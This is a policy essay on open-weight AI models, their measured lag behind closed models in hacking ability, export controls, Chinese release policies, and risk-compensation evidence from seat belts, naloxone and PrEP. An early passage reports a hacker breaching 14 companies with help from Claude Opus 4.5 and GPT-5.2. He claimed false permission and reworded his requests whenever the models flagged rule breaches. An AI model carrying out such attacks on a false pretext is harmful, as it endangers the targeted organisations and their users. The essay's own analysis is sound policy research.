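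*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this argument furthest. Responding to a warning about AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

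Uren's main example is a hacker, apparently a young man in Addis Ababa, who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS reconstructed the attacks from the hacker's own files. He often gave vague instructions, and the models found the weak points, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself.

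The example supports the argument less than it first appears to. The hacker used closed American models, whose developers could still have asked him to prove that he worked for the companies he was attacking. His case shows that refusals are weak, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, but it doesn't show that a foreign release made a restriction ineffective. That claim rests on Uren's judgement of Qwen 3.6.

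Running the largest models on a desktop computer is also some way off. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than forty times what a gaming card with 32 gigabytes can hold. An attacker can rent computers to run it, but that costs money and leaves records. But smaller models are improving. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models.

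Even if Uren is right that restriction can't work, that shows only that defences are necessary, not that they will be enough. They may well be enough against fraud. But some defences against a contagious disease take years to build, so a society could be unable either to keep the capability scarce or to protect itself.

Even if a foreign rival will release a similar model in five months, defenders lose those five months if a developer releases its own model today. How much that matters depends on L, which researchers have begun to measure for hacking.

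### The measured gap in hacking skill

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between the best open models and the closed frontier at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. AISI measures the gap as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it.

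It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could do eighteen of them, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

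The second kind of test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks. A model may also stall because it can't plan over a long period, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

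The tests also show how quickly the cost of using a given skill can fall. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These are the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who runs the model elsewhere may pay more or less. Toner's argument is mainly about the cost of training a model rather than using one, but both affect how many people can attack.

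AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and with the American models that are best at hacking.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
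| Browser flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Overall score for building attacks on those flaws | 24% | 32% | not stated |

The 41 flaws come from a public test called ExploitBench and are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. "Full control" means making the victim's computer run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 often made progress towards full control but never achieved it.

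The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The test therefore compares skill, but an attacker might prefer a weaker model that co-operates to a stronger one that has to be tricked.

UK AISI and CAISI describe the results as preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was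 also easier than a real one, with nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack, in April, so Kimi K3 was only about three months behind by date of first success. It was clearly further behind on average performance, since it fell well short of the best closed models on both tests. Any single figure for the gap therefore depends on which measure is used.

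A more recent estimate covers GLM-5.3, the open model from August that Lambert considers roughly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. If that lag is measured back from its release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. Defenders would then have had longer than the four months that Lambert's comparison implies.

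| Test | Open model | Months behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI's index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

These figures don't establish that the gap is still shrinking. The newest one is at the top of AISI's July range, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April. AISI also tested only hacking, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

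On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models, again with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, anyone will be able to download a model this good in the first half of 2027.

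### How much protection a few months can buy

Suppose defenders need D months to prepare after a new skill first appears at the frontier, and open models have it after L months. If D is longer than L, attackers have the skill and defenders aren't ready for

D − L

months. An organisation that needs nine months would have been exposed for up to three months with the gap of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025. With a gap of four to seven months, it is exposed for between two and five. An organisation that needs only three months is ready in either case, and a longer delay would do nothing for it.

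The formula assumes that the organisation starts work on the first day. If it waits until the open model comes out, it is exposed for the full nine months, and the delay has only moved the dangerous period to a later date. A restriction that adds two months to L therefore gives two months of protection only to an organisation that is already at work.

Frequent jumps at the frontier make adaptation harder. AISI reported one in April and another about eight months later, in December. A hospital that needs a year to respond to each would have to start the second response before finishing the first. The second may be shorter because some of the work, such as installing updates faster, is the same each time. But Lambert mentions press reports that emergency security teams were already under strain during October's wave of disclosures. He reasonably takes this as a sign that the system is working,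 though teams at their limit have little capacity for a second wave.

### The order of 12 June

The United States tried to restrict two frontier models on its own in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The department counted using a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a German engineer at an American bank as well as a user in Beijing.

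Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

Americans lost access too, although the order wasn't aimed at them. So did defenders, including the members of Project Glasswing, who had just received Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Many of them worked outside the United States. The order covered only the two newest models, so customers could presumably return to older ones if those were good enough. A company that had rebuilt a product around Fable 5 in the model's first three days had to undo that at once. The longer-term harm may be to trust, because a foreign hospital or bank now has to consider that a decision in Washington could remove a tool overnight. Open-weight models don't carry that risk, and the order made them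 look more attractive.

It is less clear what attackers lost. No open model was as good at hacking in June, so the order kept a stronger tool from them. But Anthropic's safeguards already diverted ordinary customers' requests about hacking to a weaker model, so the order can have added only a little protection, for just over two weeks. It didn't restrict foreign developers. Moonshot released another open-weight model, Kimi 2.7 Code, while Anthropic's two models were switched off. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July, and within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for one kind of programming, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports.

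The episode is better evidence about abrupt, badly aimed restrictions than about restrictions in general. With more notice, Anthropic might have been able to check its customers' identities and keep American users and approved foreign defenders connected. The episode also showed the main advantage of closed models, since Anthropic could withdraw these two in a day, while nobody could have withdrawn Kimi K3 once its weights were public. But a government acting alone can order withdrawals only from its own companies, which in this case already had some of the strongest safeguards.

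### Chips, copying and shared tests

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points, before anyone publishes the weights. Advanced chips are the best-known candidate for such controls.

China does seem to be short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who think the shortage of computing power leaves their country about two years behind the United States. AISI measured a much shorter gap between released models. Chinese developers have partly got round the controls by smuggling in American-designed chips, using data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule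 on Chinese companies' remote use of chips, such as those in data centres abroad (see CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*). The rule is too recent to have affected any model in the tests above.

Chip controls could delay a dangerous model but also give its developer more reason to release it openly. A company needs chips to train a model and then many more to serve millions of customers. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. Cheung and Wang describe Chinese support for open weights as a deliberate response to such constraints. Chip controls therefore reduce misuse only if the delay prevents more misuse than any extra openness enables. We can't tell from the current gap whether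 it does, because we can't observe what would have happened in China without the controls.

American companies can obstruct distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, without anyone else's agreement. In October, Anthropic reported attempts to copy its Claude models on an industrial scale. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes two of the company's countermeasures. One stops users from altering the record of a conversation, a trick that helped them extract the model's reasoning. The other separates old models more strictly from new ones. The US government had not by then put the Chinese companies on its Entity List, which would have restricted American exports to them.

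These countermeasures place little burden on legitimate users, few of whom need to rewrite a conversation's history. The benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on how much time copying saves Chinese developers. Stopping all copying would lengthen the gap by that amount, whether it is two weeks or three months. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, can't hide its models' answers from paying customers, so some copying will continue.

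Shared testing gives defenders information without keeping anything from attackers. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, which gave defenders four days' warning. In that time, a hospital's staff could check that its most exposed machines have the latest updates, but they couldn't rebuild its network. The same tests would have been far more useful if Moonshot had given the institutes the model a few months before launch. Early access depends on whether Chinese companies and their government want foreign officials to see their best models before release.

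### Will China go on releasing its best models?

Foreign releases are decisions that can change, and the Chinese government has begun to reconsider them, so the fallback argument should not treat them as inevitable. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to a summary by CNAS (2026). But nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source.

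In August Cheung and Wang expected the Chinese government to settle on three tiers. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. In October the government announced draft export controls, which *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, another CNAS piece, took as a sign that it might change course. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) read the draft more cautiously, as a way for Beijing to show that it could stop the flow of models if it wanted to. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives good reason for caution, pointing out that observers have been predicting such a crackdown since January 2025 and the releases have continued.

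Companies have started to set limits of their own. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that ties release to a model's ability in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) outlines its three levels, which DeepSeek applies to each area separately:

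- A model below the best existing open-weight model can go out after the usual checks.
- A model that equals or beats the best open one, but not the frontier, needs further analysis, protective measures and approval.
- DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek would test every candidate without the filters that protect its online service, since those filters won't be there for people who download the weights. This rule is sensible, and stricter than testing only the hosted version.

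But both dividing lines move. A model with the hacking skill of Mythos Preview would have been in the top level in April. It would drop to the middle once closed models had clearly passed it, and to the bottom once another company had released a better open model. In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target. It would stop DeepSeek from being the first to give away a new dangerous skill, which would help preserve a gap of some months, but it would not limit what the company eventually releases.

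Enforcement is also uncertain. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that an ethics committee must approve releases in the upper two levels. Its members are DeepSeek managers and staff, with outside experts invited when necessary, and 刘 doubts that such promises will always be kept when they conflict with commercial interests. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. It also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. This would help only as long as users couldn't restore that ability by fine-tuning.

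If China does restrict its best models, American limits will become more useful, because L will grow. But the drafts and meetings have been largely about foreign access, and a model that stays inside China is still available to the Chinese state and to many Chinese companies. Criminals elsewhere would lose a free supply of strong models, but so would defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to investigate the attack on its own systems.

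## Do safeguards make people take more risks?

When a country relies on defences against AI harms, people may take more risks because they feel protected. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster and lose some of the safety benefit. Economists and public health researchers have argued about this effect, called risk compensation, for fifty years. Their evidence comes from drivers, drug users and patients, and it may not apply to AI developers.

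### How much would behaviour have to change?

As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 car crashes a year kill 100 people inside the cars and 20 pedestrians. Seat belts then halve the chance that someone in the car dies in a crash, but don't protect pedestrians.

| | Crashes | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belts | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Belts, same driving | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
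| Belts, partial offset | 1,400 | 70 | 28 | 98 |
| Belts, full offset | 1,714 | 86 | 34 | 120 |
| Belts, net increase in harm | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

With 1,400 crashes, the belts save 22 lives instead of 50, so riskier driving cancels just over half of their benefit. With 2,000 crashes, people in cars are as safe as they were without belts and presumably arrive sooner, but twice as many pedestrians die. Compensation can therefore make belts harmful overall even if drivers never put themselves in more danger than before.

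If a safeguard removes a share s of the danger from each risky act, people have to commit

1/(1 − s)

times as many such acts before their own risk is back where it started. For a belt that halves the danger, that means twice as many crashes. For a medicine that prevents 99% of infections, it means a hundred times as many exposures. But if an antidote saves only one in ten of the people who would otherwise have died, an 11% rise in overdoses is enough to cancel the benefit. So researchers should find it easiest to detect a full offset, or to mistake something else for one, when the safeguard is weak.

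### Cars and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash (listed by Econlib). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. But in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced road deaths. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become more reckless.

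Peltzman compared death rates rather than observing anyone's driving. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts, to compare with the actual rate. The result depends heavily on that estimate, and other economists soon got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

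State laws requiring people to wear seat belts later provided a better test, because the states passed them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, used annual figures on belt use and deaths for every state. People may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which could make a simple comparison of belt use and deaths misleading, so they allowed for this when estimating the effect of belts. To test Peltzman's theory, they checked whether deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, rose with belt use.

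Cohen and Einav found no significant support for the theory that seat belts make drivers more reckless. Belts did save lives, though significantly fewer than the government's road safety agency had estimated. Slightly more reckless driving could explain some of that gap, but pedestrian deaths are more direct evidence, and they don't show it.

The finding that seat belt laws save lives has held up. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original result, a 4% to 6% fall in deaths among people in cars between 1983 and 1997. They then added 22 years of data and used a newer method that allows the laws' effects to vary by state and year. With these changes, they estimated that "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, reduce deaths by 5% to 9%, as quoted in FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt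 Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications. This suggests the offset is probably small for ordinary drivers.

### Naloxone and the disputed laws

The drug naloxone reverses an overdose of heroin or another opioid if somebody gives it in time. In the 2010s, American states passed laws to get it to more people, and critics worried that opioid users would take bigger risks with an antidote nearby.

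Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used monthly data up to 2015 to compare cities before and after their states passed naloxone access laws. Opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%, while opioid deaths didn't change on average. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. Their 2022 article, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, kept the findings on emergency visits, theft and average deaths.

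Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) found almost the opposite in *With a Little Help from My Friends*. In yearly state-level data from 1999 to 2014, the laws were associated with 9% to 10% fewer opioid deaths. Rees and colleagues also found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers in an earlier draft.

The two teams counted different laws over different years. Rees and colleagues found that deaths fell mainly in states that acted before 2011, but most states passed their laws in 2014 or later, near the end of both studies. Doleac and Mukherjee think their estimates are more precise because they used monthly local data and controlled for more of the other opioid laws.

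A change in the product probably matters more. Until 2016 most naloxone came as an injection, which meant drawing the right dose into a syringe. In February of that year Narcan, a nasal spray that an untrained bystander could use, went on sale. In *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024) separated the effect of the spray from the effect of laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone to anyone who might need it for themselves or somebody else. The figures below are quarterly changes per 100,000 people, compared with states that had no such law. The death figures exclude deaths that involved fentanyl or other synthetic opioids.

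| | Extra naloxone prescriptions filled | Change in opioid deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed in 2010–2015, before Narcan | 1.41 | No significant change |
| The same states once Narcan was on sale | 9.20 | −0.14 |
| Law passed after Narcan's arrival | 12.31 | −0.64 |

Before Narcan, the laws got very little extra naloxone to people, so a study of those years could find no fall in deaths even if no user had changed their behaviour. Deaths fell once the antidote was more widely available. The fall of 0.14 is only weakly significant, but the fall of 0.64 is much clearer, and deaths from cocaine, which naloxone can't reverse, didn't change.

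Fentanyl may have distorted these results. It is many times stronger than heroin and took over much of the drug supply after 2016. If it spread faster in the states with new laws, some deaths there would have moved out of the category that Peet and colleagues counted. They found no reduction in deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, whose overdoses often take several doses of naloxone to reverse.

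Emergency visits are also hard to interpret. Naloxone keeps people alive who may overdose again, so visits can rise even if nobody takes a larger dose. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from riskier behaviour. The rise itself is now in doubt, because Alexeev (2026) re-analysed the emergency admissions in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* and found no increase. He argues that the original study misdated some laws, used invalid statistical tests and relied on Google search data that nobody can verify. According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, Alexeev also found that the hospital data for fifteen states had missing quarters. Filter is a magazine that supports measures like naloxone, but the objections are specific enough for other researchers to check.

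Studies that follow individual users do not need to establish when a law took effect. The systematic review *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse, Djordjevic et al., 2022) covered seven studies with 2,578 participants who had received take-home naloxone. Five of the studies measured heroin use, and none of those found an overall increase. However, none of the seven was a randomised trial, and people who sign up for a naloxone programme may be more careful than other users. Such studies also miss anyone who starts taking opioids because an antidote exists.

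The argument that people offset much of naloxone's benefit by taking more risks now looks weak. It rested mostly on emergency visits, thefts and the fact that deaths did not fall, and each of these has another plausible explanation.

### Clean needles and deaths from overdose

Syringe exchanges give clean needles to people who inject drugs so that they don't catch HIV from shared ones. Clean needles don't prevent overdoses, so if they make injecting seem safer and people inject more, HIV infections could fall while overdose deaths rise.

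Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, found this pattern. She compared 79 American counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. In her preferred estimate, new HIV diagnoses fell by about one a year per 100,000 people, or 15%. Opioid deaths rose by about two per 100,000, or 22%. By these figures, the exchanges did more harm than good, since most people with HIV can live a long life on treatment.

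The estimates for deaths are more robust than those for HIV. Packham ran 105 versions of the analysis. Opioid deaths rose in all of them, and the rise was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 76. HIV diagnoses fell in 95, but the fall was significant in only 24, even by a looser standard. She also found more emergency visits and more arrests for opioid possession. At an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment.

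The exchanges may still not have caused the extra deaths, which came mainly in counties whose exchanges opened from 2013 onwards, when fentanyl was arriving. Counties are most likely to open exchanges when many people there inject drugs, and those are the people fentanyl kills. Deaths in the two groups of counties had followed similar paths beforehand, which is reassuring, but fentanyl might have hit the counties with exchanges harder anyway. McKenna, who reviewed the paper for the think tank R Street, objects to the lack of direct evidence that clients took more risks, and Packham says she couldn't analyse drug use directly.

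Researchers at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, published a simulation in June 2026 that appears to contradict her. It projected that cuts in federal funding for exchanges could cause up to 39,600 additional deaths over five years, including 15,600 from overdoses. But its results depend on what the researchers assumed exchanges do, so it can't test whether exchanges change how often people inject.

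If Packham is right, risk compensation has caused harm through a risk that the safeguard doesn't cover, much as drivers wearing seat belts would kill pedestrians if they drove more recklessly. The obvious remedy would be to cover that risk too. Over half of syringe exchanges already hand out naloxone, and Packham thinks money for addiction treatment might prevent more deaths.

### HIV medication and HPV vaccination

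People without HIV can take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that is more than 99% effective at preventing infection. By the formula above, someone who takes it properly would have to increase their exposure to HIV about a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. The more realistic concern is that people stop using condoms and catch other infections.

The review *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* reports that several randomised trials found no increase in self-reported risky sex. In some early trials, however, participants didn't know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo, so they had little reason to take more risks. Later studies of people who knew they were protected have had mixed results.

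*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dakar in which researchers randomly chose which of 500 sex workers to refer for PrEP first. All of those who started the medicine knew what they were taking, and they had a financial reason to use condoms less, because clients pay more for sex without one. Three to eight months later, the share who had used a condom with each of their last three clients was 11 percentage points higher in the group referred first. Clinic visits may partly explain this, since they can bring free condoms and advice. But the analysis covered only 308 of the women and relied on their own reports. Even with nearly everyone taking part, the trial would probably have missed a change of less than about 13 points in condom use with the last client.

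Laboratory tests are harder to misreport than condom use. In *Questioning risk compensation*, von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) followed 1,326 PrEP users in and around Copenhagen, almost all of them men who have sex with men. Diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35 to 81 per 100 person-years after they started PrEP. Much of the increase was due to more frequent testing. After adjustment for testing frequency and age, it was 35%.

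The rise in infections began 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP. The researchers conclude that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks. That is plausible, but a recent infection was also one of the ways to qualify for PrEP in Denmark, so part of the rise just before the start was to be expected. When the researchers left out the six months before each person started, the adjusted increase was 91%. That figure is probably too high, because leaving out those months removes real infections from the "before" period. The two calculations give a range for the increase, but they don't establish how much of it PrEP caused.

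*HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, a cohort study of young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles, associated PrEP with about 2.5 more condomless sex partners over six months. Gonorrhoea and chlamydia didn't increase, though the men were also tested more often while on PrEP, and prompt treatment may have stopped infections from spreading. Some people probably use condoms less on PrEP, but this offsets very little of its protection against HIV.

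The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, raised the same fear about teenage girls. The best evidence comes from Ontario, which began offering the vaccine to eighth-grade girls in 2007. Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2015) compared about 260,000 girls born just before and just after the programme's cut-off date. These girls are alike except in whether they could get the free vaccine, so the study avoids comparing families who chose vaccination with families who refused it. It found no evidence that vaccination raised the combined rate of pregnancy and sexually transmitted infection. The estimate was a 4% fall, with a plausible range from a 19% fall to a 14% rise.

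### What prohibition does to behaviour

People respond to restrictions as well as to safeguards. Someone who witnesses an overdose is often using drugs too, and may not call for help for fear of arrest. Carrying a syringe of naloxone could also be a legal risk. According to a Cato Institute brief on work by Rees and colleagues, removing criminal liability for possessing naloxone was associated with 13% fewer opioid deaths, while naloxone laws that kept that liability had no clear effect.

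People can also switch to something more dangerous. OxyContin pills release a strong opioid painkiller over many hours, but people could crush the original pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or inject. This restriction was well targeted because it made misuse harder while still letting doctors prescribe the drug to people in pain.

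Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, studied what misusers did next. The new pill reached every state at once, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. They instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been between 2004 and 2009, because the change would matter most where misuse was common. Heroin deaths grew faster after 2010 in the states with more misuse. The economists estimate that the new pill explains as much as 80% of the roughly threefold rise in heroin deaths nationwide.

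The restriction reduced misuse of OxyContin, as its designers intended. But Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that a heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death it prevented, which is a full offset in the terms used for safeguards. The longer-run effect may be worse, because Peet and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2018 study, cite evidence that misuse before 2010 also strongly predicts later growth in overdose deaths of all kinds.

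This is good evidence that restricting one product can fail when many people are already addicted to it and can easily buy a close substitute. It doesn't show that restricting supply always fails. If OxyContin had been hard to crush when it went on sale in 1996, fewer people might have become addicted to it, and fewer would have been looking for heroin in 2010. The study also can't directly measure the total national effect, because it measures only how much worse some states did than others.

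Other restrictions on drugs have had better results. Doleac and Mukherjee cite research on a sudden, severe heroin shortage in Australia, which raised the price and led existing users to take less heroin over the long term. They also cite a study of American databases that track each patient's opioid prescriptions. The databases reduced overdose deaths but also made it harder for people in pain to get treatment. By a rough estimate, the gains and losses were about equal.

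Loosening a restriction doesn't reliably undo the harm either. In March 2020 British Columbia began a "safer supply" policy, which offered drug users prescribed opioids as an alternative to the street supply. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* compared the province with others in Canada and found that the policy was associated with 1.66 more opioid hospitalisations per 100,000 people. The policy began in the same month as the COVID-19 lockdowns, which may have affected provinces differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a legal supply simply replaces an illegal one.

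### When is compensation likely?

People have to notice a safeguard before they can respond to it. A driver feels better brakes every day but may never learn that the steering column absorbs energy in a crash. A girl vaccinated against HPV at thirteen may hardly think about the virus when she starts having sex, and she still has pregnancy and other infections to worry about. Awareness can also grow over time, and Toh and colleagues suggest that this may be why risk compensation seems more evident in recent studies of PrEP than in early ones.

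For people to take more risks, the safeguard also has to make the consequences less unpleasant for them. Naloxone makes an overdose less deadly, but it puts a regular user into sudden, severe withdrawal, and someone else has to be there to give it. The drug users interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* said they would go to great lengths to avoid it, and one who had received it described the worst pain he had ever felt. All of them denied taking more risks because it was available, though some thought that other people might. Car insurance removes a large cost for the driver without adding anything unpleasant. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a study in which it led to a large increase in road deaths, and contrast this with Cohen and Einav's work, which found only a small response to seat belts.

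Finally, people take extra risks only if they want to and are able to. A Formula One driver who wants to win can go faster in a safer car, but a commuter in a traffic jam can't. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety improvements between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers reacted most to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. People with HIV also had both the desire and the ability to take more risks when treatment improved in the 1990s. Doleac and Mukherjee summarise research which found that treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners. Part of this increase came from better health rather than recklessness, because many patients had previously been too ill to have much of a sex life.

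The same conditions help predict who will get around a restriction. People addicted to OxyContin were almost certain to notice that they could no longer crush the pills, they badly wanted an opioid, and many could buy heroin. People who were only curious about the pills had much less reason to look for a dealer.

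## Would better defences make AI developers and governments careless?

A driver who speeds because they have a seat belt, or a drug user who takes more because naloxone is nearby, risks their own life, which limits how far most of them will go. An AI developer imposes most of its risk on other people. If its model helps someone shut down a hospital, the patients suffer most, and the hospital and its insurer pay most of the costs. The developer may face lawsuits, lost customers or new rules, but these usually harm it much less than the attack harms everyone else.

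Attackers aren't trying to protect themselves from their own attacks, so a better mail filter won't make a phisher careless, though he may switch to another target. The studies of drivers and drug users apply better to the hospital's staff, who may click on links more freely once they trust the filter.

For developers, the main worry is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because somebody else bears the harm. This differs from risk compensation, where people take more risks because an act has become safer. If taxpayers fund defences and compensate victims, fewer people sue the developer or demand new laws, so the developer faces fewer consequences for releasing a model early.

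Suppose AI misuse costs a society 100 a year, and releasing a new model early would add 40. Strong defences cut both figures by three quarters. The developer earns 5 from the early release and bears a fifth of the added cost.

| | Extra harm from early release | Developer's share of it | Developer's choice | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 40 | 8 | Wait | 100 |
| Strong defences | 10 | 2 | Release early | 35 |

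The defences still prevent a lot of harm, but total harm would have fallen to 25 if the developer had waited. Early release causes 10 in harm and earns the developer 5, so it is a net loss unless customers gain more than 5 from having the model sooner. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would have waited in both cases.

The defences change the developer's behaviour only because it bears some of the harm. If it bore a twentieth, its share of the harm from an early release would be only 2 even with weak defences, and it would release early anyway. Defences can't make a developer careless if it already ignores the harm to others. They are most likely to change the behaviour of a moderately careful developer.

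### How competition can use up a safety gain

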